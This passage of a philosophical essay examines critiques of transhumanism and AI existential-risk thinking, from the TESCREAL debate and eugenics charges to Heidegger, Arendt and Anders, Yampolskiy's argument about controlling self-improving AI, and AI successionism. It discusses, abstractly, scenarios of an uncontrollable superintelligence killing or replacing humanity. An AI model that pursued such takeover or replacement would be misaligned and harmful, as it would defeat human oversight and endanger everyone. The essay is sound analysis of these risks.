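- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, on whose mailing list Yudkowsky posted as a teenager.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is coming.
- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wants posthumans to settle space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism, here meaning the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason and decide better.
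- Effective altruism, the attempt to find out by evidence and reason how to do the most good.
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres claim in their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that these movements share their roots and many of their members, expect either paradise or doom, harbour discriminatory attitudes, and have great influence through the billionaires who fund them. They argue that such beliefs drive the race to build AGI, although they accept that many people who work on it don't hold them. They also object that a system meant to do everything is unsafe, because nobody can design tests to establish what people should use it for. This objection is a good one, but it has nothing to do with posthumans or transhumanism.

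The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label helps outsiders. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. They disagree about AI research, which Yudkowsky wants to halt, while Andreessen thinks that sick and hungry people whom AI could save will die if it is delayed. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything.

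The label doesn't show which policies the people it covers support, just as a peasant who had learned the term "liberal democracy" would still not know which party wanted to raise taxes. Torres says in Truthdig that AI's doomers and accelerationists differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Anyone choosing a policy needs to know about that difference, because it leads doomers to demand a halt to AI development and accelerationists to demand that it go faster.

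### Terminal and final extinction

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, distinguishes two ways in which humans could disappear. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out. Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out without leaving any successors. In Truthdig, Torres uses this distinction against Yudkowsky and Soares. The argument goes roughly like this:

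1. *Homo sapiens* could die out and leave posthuman successors, which would be terminal extinction but not final extinction.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity", so they oppose only final extinction.
3. If anyone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, it will kill everyone.
4. If its makers can control it, they will use it to bring about a world of posthumans, in which our species will lose its place and eventually disappear.
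5. So our species will die out either way.
6. So people who care about our species should want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about step 3. Step 1 is also sound, and it exposes an ambiguity in the term "human extinction". Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would welcome its replacement. Some longtermists count any successors with a moral status comparable to ours as human.

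Torres calls this wide use of "humanity" a linguistic trick. But the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns writes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways and have not agreed on one, and she quotes an earlier remark by Torres that the definitions are "equally legitimate". Using a legitimate definition is a trick only if the writer lets readers assume a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares may have done this in a book for the general public, though they also write there that humanity should not "be replaced by something bleak", which leaves open whether a less bleak replacement would be acceptable.

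The ambiguity does not weaken their main warning. In the catastrophe they describe, an AI kills everyone and leaves nothing they would call a successor, so humanity goes extinct in both senses. A reader who takes "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens* is not misled about the danger, but may misunderstand what the two men want to happen after it has passed, which matters for step 6.

The word "only" also makes step 2 too strong. Yudkowsky would give up the species for caring successors if there were no other way, which shows that he thinks final extinction is worse than terminal extinction, but not that he thinks terminal extinction is fine. Nearly all of Torres's evidence on this point comes from Yudkowsky, although Torres accuses Soares too.

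### Whether success would end our species

The argument depends most on step 4. Torres argues in Truthdig that posthumans would have no reason to keep an inferior species around, except perhaps as pets. But Yudkowsky would not say that an AI's makers had solved alignment if the AI got rid of people who wanted to stay as they were. Solving alignment would end our species only if the makers intended that result, people chose it, or posthumans later turned on humans.

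As evidence of intention, Torres quotes a conversation in which Yudkowsky imagines that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Yudkowsky more likely meant moving people out than killing them, though the quote on its own sounds like a plan for mass murder. He had just described a happy future of "beings of light" living in a vast computer powered by the sun, and he seems to be wondering whether people would be sentimental enough to preserve the old planet. Still, he doesn't say what would happen to anyone who refused to leave, and a person who wants to remain human would ask about that.

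Torres also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Being transformed is different from being killed. Suppose the population stays at eight billion, and in each generation a tenth of the remaining unenhanced families choose to have enhanced children. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, 12 per cent of people are still unenhanced. The last of them disappear after about 217 generations, which is more than 5,000 years. This is terminal extinction, even though nobody has died early. If an AI killed everyone in a week and then carried on as a worthy successor, that would also be terminal extinction, but the two outcomes are hardly equally bad.

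This argument depends on a distinction from Torres's own work on the ethics of extinction, between Going Extinct, the process, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. Others follow the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the second also prevents all future generations from existing.

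Torres has sided with the first view in academic writing. On that view, if our species faded away through free choices and nobody suffered, its absence would not be bad in itself. The objection to a controlled superintelligence would then have to be that the choices were not free or that people did suffer. Yet in Truthdig Torres also wants people to value the species "as an end in itself", which implies that even a freely chosen disappearance would be a loss. That is hard to reconcile with the first view. In the Truthdig essay on "Team Human", Torres also defines real humanists as people who oppose our replacement "within the next few centuries or millennia", so a change that took 5,000 years might be slow enough to satisfy them.

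There are good reasons to doubt that the choices would be free, though. One concerns uploading, the proposed transfer of a mind to a computer. Torres argues that an upload would not be the original person, because software can be copied, and if one of two copies died, the person would be both alive and dead. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci describes pressing the upload button as suicide. Torres's argument shows only that two uploads cannot both be the original person, and leaves open whether a single one could be. But the uncertainty is still alarming, because if a billion people uploaded themselves and Pigliucci was right, they would all have died by mistake. The uploads would have their memories and would report that everything had gone well.

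The other reason is social pressure. Parents who wanted ordinary children might feel unable to have them if an ordinary adult had no chance of finding work. Every family would make its own choice, and most might dislike the result. Torres says in Truthdig that a supposedly liberal programme of enhancement would restrict freedom in practice. This is a serious problem for transhumanists, who define their view by people's freedom to use technology and say less about protecting those who refuse it. It does not follow that our species would die out. Unenhanced humans could survive for a very long time but have no say in anything.

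### From Julian Huxley to digital eugenics

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton founded eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. "Positive" eugenicists encouraged people with supposedly good traits to have more children, and "negative" ones tried to stop the supposedly unfit from having any. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws that eugenicists had promoted. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. The second began late in the twentieth century, when genetic technology made improvement within one generation seem possible. Supporters of this second wave wanted parents to decide rather than the state.

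Huxley, the British biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, was also president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia. Gebru recalls that she expected a roundabout connection between eugenics and AGI, and was surprised to find a direct one. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that the goal of building AGI is largely "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition" and that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the wish to do away with human biology altogether, by uploading minds or building separate AIs to replace us.

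The eugenics charge could mean that transhumanists share intellectual ancestors with eugenicists, reason in the same way, or would do the same things to people. The evidence for each claim is very different.

The shared ancestry is documented and is a reason to check which eugenic ideas the later movements have kept, but it proves little. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and Fisher, whose theorem Verdon borrowed, was both a founder of modern statistics and a eugenicist. Using Fisher's methods does not make a drug trial eugenic.

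Some transhumanists have kept much of the reasoning behind eugenics. When Yudkowsky says that an IQ of 120 is better for a girl than 110, he compares two conditions of one person, as a doctor does when treating lead poisoning. But he is ranking possible people when he compares having an ordinary child to having a disabled one. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, goes much further. He argues that finite resources might support better lives in artificial creatures than in humans, so people should have artificial children and "engineer our extinction".

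Shiller reasons that if a given amount of resources would produce more welfare in one kind of being than in another, people should create the first kind. Applied to children, this rule leads to the negative eugenicists' conclusion that people should create children without disabilities rather than children who need expensive care. Shiller would presumably reject that conclusion, but he would need a further principle to block it, and a principle strong enough to protect disabled people might protect humanity as well. The eugenics charge is strongest against anyone who, like this rule, ranks beings by how well their lives go and recognises no other claim they might have, but it does not apply to someone who only wants a cure for ageing.

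The policies have much less in common. Eugenicists used state power to stop people having children, whereas transhumanists say people should be free to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares currently ask governments to halt AI, which is not a eugenic measure. Shared reasoning could still lead to shared policies later, particularly if posthumans came to control the resources.

As evidence of discriminatory attitudes, Torres mentions in Truthdig that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Examples like this are a fair criticism of the people concerned, but they can't show how common such attitudes are among longtermists, or whether they are more common there than among other academics and engineers. In *Disabling Intelligences*, Quinn (2026) reviews a book by Rua Williams that instead argues that existing AI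 systems already discriminate and devalue human labour. Researchers can test that claim by examining the systems, whatever the builders believe about posthumans.

### Paradise without God

Gebru and Torres also regard the seven movements as something like a religion, with an AI apocalypse and an AI heaven. Torres describes a secular faith invented by twentieth-century atheists whose lives lacked meaning. Scholars of religion had noticed the resemblance earlier and described it with less hostility. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, set out four features that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil share with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers:

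- They divide the world in two, with mind and machine on one side and body and biology on the other.
- They feel alienated from the present world, because biological minds learn slowly and die.
- They expect a glorious new world, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire", to replace it.
- They expect human beings to enter that world in a transformed state, as uploaded minds.

Sigal Samuel of Vox traces the hope further back, to the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola. In his *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), God tells Adam that he has no fixed nature and may sink to the level of the beasts or rise to the divine. Samuel then turns to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who thought that evolution was drawing all minds together towards an "Omega Point" in God. Huxley admired Teilhard and wrote an introduction to the English edition of his main book,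 but he kept the idea of ascent and dropped God. Samuel ends with Kurzweil, who expects machine intelligence to spread until the universe wakes up.

Some links are stronger than others. Huxley certainly knew Teilhard's work, but Kurzweil's forecasts rest mainly on trends in computing, and he could have reached them without either man. Citing Pico as an ancestor also creates a problem for the accusers, because he was one of the best-known humanists of the Renaissance. If transhumanists descend from him, that supports Yudkowsky's claim that transhumanism continues the humanist tradition. It also makes the humanism charge look weaker, since Pico held that human beings have no fixed essence.

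Even a perfect line of descent would not show that a belief is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers settled the matter with telescopes. What ancestry can do is lower the value of popularity as evidence. In the usual formula,

odds after = odds before × *P*(popular if true) / *P*(popular if false).

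If people have longed for paradise for thousands of years, many will believe that a machine can provide it whether or not one can. Widespread belief is then almost equally likely in either case, so the fact that many engineers believe in the Singularity is almost no evidence for it, though their arguments are as strong as before.

Yudkowsky also fits the pattern less well than Moravec or Kurzweil. Apocalyptic writers assured the faithful that they would win in the end, but he thinks that everyone will almost certainly lose unless governments intervene. Brennan argues that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about that. If a community that works together for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". This is a good answer to the label "religion", but it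 doesn't address the worry that people who expect a paradise may accept terrible harm to reach it.

### Brennan's reply

Brennan thinks Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Torres objects to Yudkowsky's claim that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan answers that moral philosophers routinely ask repugnant questions, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, to find out where people's intuitions and principles conflict. Nobody could actually put specks in that many eyes, and when effective altruists face a practical version of such a question, they tend to be cautious. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, for example, advises people against harmful jobs.

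Brennan admits that effective altruists and rationalists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy, and that the danger comes from this. They talk about getting off the "crazy train" before an argument leads them to an atrocity, but they find it hard to give a principled reason for stopping at one point and not another. Brennan's defence therefore works better for dust specks than for Yudkowsky's hypothetical about sacrificing humanity. The hypothetical is only a thought experiment for now, but if somebody could build the successors Yudkowsky described, his answer would be a reasonable guide to what he might support.

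Brennan also objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. The extinction argument doesn't apply to an effective altruist who worries about AI but has no interest in becoming posthuman. Other critics of the field acknowledge its variety. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attacks a "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, utilitarianism and longtermism, but says that neither effective altruism nor the study of existential risk is monolithic.

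But Brennan goes too far in claiming that the disagreement about priorities is purely factual, so that anyone who expected AI to kill us within 30 years would worry about it whatever their philosophy. In his two papers, Bostrom recommended a long delay when he counted future people and often a short one when he didn't, even for the same level of risk.

The essay ends with a counterattack that resembles the nostalgia charge. In 2021 Torres called on people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and has also called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to control nature. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent today, and that many disabled people would die without ventilators, incubators or cheap daily pills. This is an effective reply to a call to halt all technology, and an embarrassing one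 for Torres, who accuses others of ableism. Brennan allows that Torres may have meant something milder. But a ban on superintelligence would not take away these treatments, so the counterattack is no argument against such a ban.

### How long a ban should last

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that transhumanists adopted the language of safety as a strategy. She cites a 2002 document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to stress safety and fairness to win public support. On her account, transhumanists admitted the dangers of AI and biotechnology in advance so they could keep promoting both. This may help explain why some companies warn about AI while building it. It does not explain Yudkowsky and Soares well, since people secretly promoting superintelligence would be unlikely to campaign for governments to stop its development.

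Torres also wants a shutdown, but disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about why and for how long. Brennan adds that Torres criticises Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes to enforce a treaty, but that Torres doesn't explain how anyone could enforce a permanent ban without threatening force.

Torres has a second argument for permanence, which doesn't depend on what transhumanists want. It comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares controlling a self-improving AI to perpetual motion. Because the system keeps rewriting itself, its makers would need a "perpetual safety device" that guaranteed that every new version was safe. If no such device is possible, waiting for alignment research is pointless.

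The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the laws of physics forbid perpetual motion and Yampolskiy names no similar law about safety. Suppose that people have a 1 per cent chance of losing control in every year. The chance that they keep control for *n* years is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls below a half after 69 years and keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the chance that they ever lose control is less than

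1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%.

Lasting safety therefore requires the yearly risk to shrink fast enough, but it does not require a perfect guarantee. Nobody has shown that the risk would shrink, and an AI that kept getting cleverer could easily make it grow.

A permanent ban also has to hold for ever. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that some government or company breaks it, it is more likely than not to fail within 69 years. People who expect it to fail have a reason to work on alignment while it lasts, even if they never want anyone to build a superintelligence.

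## Existential risk studies read through Heidegger, Arendt and Anders

Gebru and Torres object to what transhumanists want for our species. Heidegger objected more generally to an attitude to the world that he found in nearly everyone who lives with modern technology. He wrote, in a line quoted in a Hannah Arendt Center essay on technology, that we remain "unfree and chained to technology, whether we passionately affirm or deny it". If he was right, his criticism also applies to people who love technology, and transhumanists may even be the best example of what he meant.

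Hecker's *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018) is a Cambridge dissertation about the research field that grew out of Bostrom's idea of existential risk, which covers lost potential as well as extinction. It draws on Heidegger and two of his students, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) and her first husband, Günther Anders (1902–1992), who campaigned against nuclear weapons.

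### Progress or perish

Most people who warn of doom start from a particular danger, such as nuclear war. Existential risk researchers, as Hecker observes, start from extinction itself and work backwards to everything that might cause it. The future then looks like one large problem of technological optimisation. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Sooner or later an asteroid, a supervolcano or the death of the sun would wipe out humanity if people did nothing.
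2. With good enough technology, people could prevent or survive any of these events.
3. So a natural extinction would really be a failure to prepare.
4. For the foreseeable future, however, the greatest danger comes from technology itself.
5. So people must keep developing technology, but in the safest possible order.

The physicist David Deutsch gives an example that fits step 3. Before anyone knew how to make fire, people must have died of cold on top of materials that could have saved them. Deutsch thinks the weather killed them only in a "parochial" sense, and that the deeper explanation is ignorance.

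Hecker concludes that existential risk studies has come to treat technology as humanity's destiny. On this view, people either perfect technology or perish, an end to technological development would be an existential catastrophe, and politics and ethics merely help the process along. Bostrom reinforces this view with his "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them. This resembles Ellul's view that once conditions are ripe, almost anyone who attacks a technical problem will solve it. But Bostrom thinks people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, and should develop the protective ones first.

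Bostrom's 2026 paper fits this description better than anything Hecker could have cited in 2018, since it contains a formula for the best date to launch superintelligence. Still, "destiny" is too strong a word. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Hecker quotes, took ten million years as a typical lifetime for a successful species. At that rate, the natural risk of extinction during a century without new technology is about one in 100,000. People could accept all five steps and still stop for a century, or for ten, while they argued about what future they wanted. Bostrom's reason for hurrying, that people now alive are dying, is a separate argument.

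### Curing technology with technology

People usually think of technology as a set of neutral tools. On this view, if a tool does harm, someone designed or used it badly, so the remedy is to master it better. Heidegger called conduct based on this idea "technological behaviour", and Hecker thinks existential risk research is a clear case of it. Researchers describe gene editing or AI as "dual-use", meaning people can use them for good or ill, but this is true of every tool. When researchers try to make a dangerous technology safe, they still treat the world as material to manage, and so strengthen the attitude that produced the danger.

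Heidegger counted even talk of catastrophe as technological behaviour, along with any attempt to explain the present in terms of "decline and loss". The second claim complicates the charge of nostalgia, because a nostalgic person explains the present in exactly those terms. It also complicates Heidegger's own position, because his account of what people have lost since the Greeks sounds very similar, although he would deny that he was calculating anything.

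Hecker's reading fits alignment research better than it fits the campaign for a halt. An engineer who tries to give an AI the right goals is trying to solve a problem of technology with more technology. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build a superintelligence with present methods, so they don't treat today's AI as a neutral tool that needs a wiser user. But they do want a superintelligence later, so a Heideggerian could reply that they have only postponed the attempt at mastery.

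Whether technological behaviour is a fault depends on what people could do instead, and Heidegger had little to suggest. He thought that no group of statesmen or scientists could "brake or direct" history in the atomic age. He asked what people who feared the hydrogen bomb were still waiting for, "if the terrible has already happened". He meant that people already encountered things only as resources. He also called mechanised farming essentially the same as the Nazi extermination camps. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas complained that Heidegger levels every difference. Hecker answers that Heidegger was pointing to a common origin and need not have thought the two equally bad. That may rule out the worst interpretation, but someone who wants to prevent disasters has to know which are worse. Hecker accepts that Heidegger's thought leads to an impasse here, and turns to Arendt and Anders because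 they thought people should act to prevent extinction.

### A machine that sees only atoms

Existential risk researchers fear superintelligence much as Heidegger feared technology. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI such as the paperclip maximiser doesn't hate anyone, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Anders had written much the same about the atom bomb, which treats a human being, a loaf of bread and a forest alike as mere matter. Hecker thinks the resemblance arises because a superintelligence with goals of its own would no longer be a tool. Researchers who imagine one therefore have to drop the idea that technology is neutral.

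The resemblance extends to the technical work. An AI receives data in which nothing is marked as a person. Before its makers can get it to care about people, they must get it to distinguish them from the rest of the world, as humans do without thinking. Hecker sees engineers as now having to solve Heidegger's old problem of reconciling scientific description with ordinary experience.

Existential risk researchers look more like unwitting heirs to Heidegger's worry than the best example of it. The important difference is that Heidegger feared people would come to see everything as raw material, whereas Yudkowsky fears that a machine will, and he fears it because he doesn't see people that way.

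Hecker nonetheless finds a paradox in the field, because it tries to save humanity using a scientific outlook in which "humanity" is just another process that people could alter. The paradox seems weaker than Hecker suggests. A surgeon can describe a heart as a pump without forgetting that it belongs to a patient, and the surgeon's concern for the patient never came from that description. The problem arises when people expect science to supply their values as well. Verdon tried to derive a movement's aims from thermodynamics and ended up with no reason to prefer humans. Yudkowsky starts from a list of goods that he didn't derive from physics, and accepting physics doesn't require him to give it up.

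### Ashamed of having been born

In the first volume of *The Obsolescence of Humanity* (1956), Anders described Promethean shame, the embarrassment people feel before the machines they have made because engineers made the machines to a specification, whereas people were merely born. According to the Hannah Arendt Center, he thought people wanted to be products, with replaceable or upgradable parts, and had come to regard themselves as a "defective design". In his retelling of the Icarus story, the wings could conquer the skies if only they could drop Icarus as ballast.

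Hecker finds this shame in discussions of what Torres, who was then still working within the field, called "agential risk". Torres asked in 2017 who would destroy the world if enough people had the means. Suppose that a million people could do it, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that the world survives the year is then

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

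Torres suggested that people might need biological and moral enhancement to manage such risks. The ethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have considered drugs or genetic changes that would improve people's morals, and Bostrom has considered global surveillance. In each case people must adapt to their tools. Hecker points out that perfecting human beings, which older utopians wished to do, now begins to look like a condition of survival.

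Under the same formula, however, restricting access would also reduce the risk. If only a hundred people have the means, the chance of surviving the year rises to 99.99 per cent, even if no one becomes a better person. Someone who overlooks this option may well be suffering from Promethean shame. But Yudkowsky and Soares have not overlooked it, since they, like Torres now, want no one to have the technology.

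Anders's description fits some of today's enthusiasts very well. Moravec's machines leave human society behind like scaffolding, and Faggella looks forward to an AI as far above people as people are above rodents. Both would gladly let such machines carry on without people. Yudkowsky fits the description only in part. In a 2008 passage quoted by Hecker, he argued that minds with the usual human mixture of wisdom and foolishness could not survive another million years, so people would need help from something smarter. That sounds like embarrassment about human competence. But he is horrified by the paperclip maximiser, which also matches Anders's image of wings without Icarus because it is hugely capable and free of human concerns. He judges the machine by a human standard and finds it worthless, which is the reverse of what Anders described.

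One of Anders's memories shows a further limit. At fifteen, on his way home from France after the First World War, he saw a row of soldiers on a station platform who had lost their legs and seemed to begin at the hip. Someone had leaned them against a wall to wait for the train. The essay from the Hannah Arendt Center calls these men transhumans, because their wheelchairs and artificial limbs would become part of them. But a man in that row who wanted new legs wanted to walk, and his wish had nothing to do with envy of machines. Most of what Bostrom says about ageing expresses a similar wish, which is much older than the machines that are supposed to have caused it.

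### Existence as a gift

In the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt raised a related worry, that modern people were rebelling against "human existence as it has been given" and wanted to exchange it for "something he has made himself". She thought that whether to make this exchange was a political question of the first order, which scientists cannot settle for everyone else. She did not claim that the exchange was impossible or that nature forbids it. Anders thought people were embarrassed that nobody had designed them, but Arendt valued birth for this reason, since it means a newcomer may begin something unplanned.

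Arendt's account of technology explains why the rebellion troubled her. Craftsmen used to take materials from nature and build a lasting home of houses, tools and institutions that outlived their makers. When modern scientists split atoms, they start natural processes that would never have happened otherwise. Hecker stresses that she thought nobody could foresee how such actions would turn out, even with more careful planning.

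Yudkowsky agrees with Arendt about unpredictable processes, and he warns that companies are about to start one. He also rejects human existence as given, and does so more thoroughly than almost anyone she could have had in mind. But everyone rejects some of what is given, as parents do when they vaccinate a child. Arendt's point is most useful as a question about who decides. It counts against a company that sets out to replace the human condition without asking anyone, and much less against a person who takes a drug to slow ageing.

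### Mortality as a defect

Schuster and Woods (2021) are surprised in *Calamity Theory* that existential risk researchers never discuss the word "existential". Existentialist philosophers have long written about anxious, mortal people, and they see mortality as a condition of caring about anything. Bostrom treats it as one of the problems to solve, though he seems at first to be writing about the same people.

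Schuster and Woods draw mainly on Heidegger's *Being and Time* for the idea that things matter to people because their lives are limited and can go wrong. On this account, people care about things from the start, rather than first observing neutral objects and then deciding which to care about. Schuster and Woods compare a being with nothing to lose to a chess program that always wins, and ask whether there is still a game. In their view, Bostrom's way of protecting human existence would remove the vulnerability that makes it human.

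If sound, this is a serious objection to invulnerability, but Bostrom doesn't promise invulnerability. At the death rate he assumes after a successful launch, half of the people alive at the start would be dead within about 970 years. People could still lose friends, limbs and everything they had worked for, and they would have centuries more life to lose than people have now. Schuster and Woods themselves discuss the eventual death of the sun and every other star, which even posthumans would have to face. Longer lives would therefore still be finite. A mother also doesn't seem to care for her daughter only because both will die by about 90.

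They have a stronger case against a future in which a superintelligence takes care of everything. Even people who lived no longer than we do might then find that little depended on them and that nobody needed their help, which is the kind of loss the existentialists feared.

Schuster and Woods also ask whether it is "just nostalgic" to want to keep the human condition as it is. The challenge comes from the philosopher Ray Brassier, who wants to use technology to remake human life for the sake of social justice. He asks, "What exactly is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death" as given. Schuster and Woods deny that nature is sacred or that people should never change it. They object to changes that nobody could undo, because people strong enough to remake the human condition might lose the power to revise what they had done. This defence isn't nostalgic, since it protects future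 choices rather than an old way of life. However, it doesn't favour accepting death, which is itself irreversible for the person who dies.

They find support in Hans Jonas, another of Heidegger's students. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that people must ensure that there will always be human beings capable of having duties, but have no duty to make those beings perfect or happy in every respect. He regarded extinction as a catastrophe without hoping for anything posthuman. This weakens one assumption behind the argument from enthusiasm, because Jonas was a pupil of the classical pessimists and took human extinction very seriously without first becoming an enthusiast.

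### Longing in the other direction

If romanticism is compatible with technology, transhumanists could want technology and still be romantics. In *Romanticism against the Machine?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh notes that people usually treat romanticism as an attempt to escape the machine, and that even philosophers who reject a romantic view of technology tend to assume the two are opposites. He finds Heidegger, Max Weber and Walter Benjamin more ambiguous, and suggests that romanticism and technology may sometimes be compatible.

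Longing for a posthuman future has much in common with longing for the past. In both cases a person finds present life incomplete and imagines a more complete one in another time, without most of the disappointments. Schuster and Woods describe an informal poll that the transhumanist researcher Anders Sandberg once took of fellow transhumanists. Many had turned to transhumanism to find meaning in life, and Sandberg thought that many were "clearly existentialist in outlook". An informal poll can't show how common this is, but it suggests that at least some transhumanists want more than a longer life.

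Transhumanists can act on their longing in a way that people nostalgic for medieval Europe cannot. Someone might cure ageing, and a researcher who tries will find out when a treatment fails, so the transhumanist's hope is easier to correct. This applies much more to particular treatments than to the general picture of posthuman bliss, which no present experiment can contradict.

Hecker finds a more literal nostalgia in the hope for a protective superintelligence. Anders called the period since 1945 an age of respite. He thought the danger of self-destruction would last as long as humanity, because people can't unlearn how to destroy themselves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hope instead that a benevolent superintelligence could end the danger. Hecker connects this hope with Anders's phrase "a nostalgia for finitude", a longing for the time when only individuals were mortal and humanity could take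 its own future for granted. But people before 1945 really were safer from this one danger, so wanting that safety back doesn't idealise the past. Hecker's better point is that if people can survive only by handing responsibility to something posthuman, the best hope of saving humanity may be to end it.

### A diagnosis that fits everyone

An enthusiast can reply that Heidegger's diagnosis is too broad. It applies to the engineer who builds an AI, the researcher who tries to make it safe, the campaigner who wants to ban it and the hermit who rejects it. Like a blood test that comes back positive for every patient, it gives us no information about any one of them.

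Heidegger was describing an age, not explaining why one person's opinions differ from another's, so his diagnosis could apply to everyone and still be right. But the comparison shows that it can't single out transhumanists or help anyone choose between a halt and a race. Promethean shame is more useful here because some people have it and others don't.

The enthusiast can add that wanting to live longer requires no theory of Being. A woman of 70 with heart disease may want another ten years to see her grandchildren grow up, and at 80 she may want ten more. She need not think of her body as a resource or feel inferior to machines. Hecker concedes something close to this, that the wish to master technology can come from a simple desire to survive, without utopian hopes. The reply applies to medicine and to the wish not to die at the hands of an AI, but not to Bostrom's further idea that staying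 human forever might be a catastrophe.

Anders might have been suspicious of the argument from enthusiasm. He thought criticising technology had become a matter of moral courage, because each critic feared being called the only reactionary left in the world and so, as the Hannah Arendt Center quotes him, "keeps his mouth shut". A critic who can point to a lifelong love of technology doesn't have this fear and may be taken more seriously. But anyone who demands this credential accepts that only people who love technology are entitled to criticise it. Anders had no such credential, and its absence did not weaken his warnings about nuclear weapons.

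## Samuel, Vallor, Williams and Pope Leo: reasons to prefer humanity

Suppose engineers build AIs that are conscious, kind and happier than any human. Nobody suffers or dies early, but people have fewer and fewer children, and after some centuries only the AIs remain. Most objections to successionism don't apply here. The successors have killed nobody, and we have assumed that these minds are worth having, which Christiano and Carlsmith thought was very hard to find out. Anyone who still sees a loss needs a reason to prefer a future with humans in it. That reason might be the kind of humanism that critics objected to in the classical pessimists.

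### Two ways of giving up on humanity

Some people see no loss in humanity's disappearance, and not all of them are enthusiastic about technology. The American critic Adam Kirsch describes two groups who deny that humanity should come first in *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*, an Atlantic article adapted from his book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023). "Anthropocene anti-humanists" hate what people have done to the natural world, and some of them welcome human extinction as a just punishment. Transhumanists admire the science and technology that did the damage, and expect it to produce better minds than ours. Kirsch thinks both groups look forward to worlds "from which we have disappeared, and rightfully so".

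Kirsch counts the philosopher David Benatar among the anti-humanists. Benatar asks what is so special about a world that contains moral agents, and thinks things will be as they should be once there are no people. Faggella would disagree, because he wants the universe to contain as much conscious life as possible. According to Kirsch, the main difference is that anti-humanists don't think the universe needs minds, whereas transhumanists think it would be meaningless without them but don't require them to be human.

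Kirsch's description fits Moravec and Faggella better than it fits someone who wants to live for a thousand years. He also expects anti-humanists and transhumanists to take the same side in many political struggles. This seems unlikely, since the anti-humanists would be glad to see industrial civilisation end and the transhumanists need its chip factories.

Still, the pairing shows that the nostalgia charge and the humanism charge are independent. On Kirsch's account, the anti-humanists long for the natural balance that existed before people disturbed it, so they are clearly nostalgic without being humanists. This raises the question of whether someone can be a humanist without being nostalgic.

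### A dignity that nobody has to earn

The most traditional defence of humanity comes from the Catholic Church. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of Catholic teaching about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", appeals to human dignity and to a duty to remain human. Catholics traditionally hold that people have this dignity because God made them in his image, so a newborn baby or a man with severe dementia has as much of it as a great physicist. If that is right, Sutton and Verdon are wrong to rank beings by intelligence, because a being cannot gain this dignity by becoming more intelligent.

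This defence does rely, openly, on a human essence. It allows much of medicine, probably including treatments for the diseases of old age. But a duty to remain human must forbid some changes, and somebody has to say which. Yudkowsky's example of the girl whose IQ rises from 110 to 120 shows why this is difficult, because she is obviously still human afterwards, and another ten points would not obviously change that.

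Consciousness would not by itself give an AI human dignity. Catholics who believe people owe kindness to animals could believe they owe it to a conscious AI too, but they would still have a reason not to let it replace us, however happy it was.

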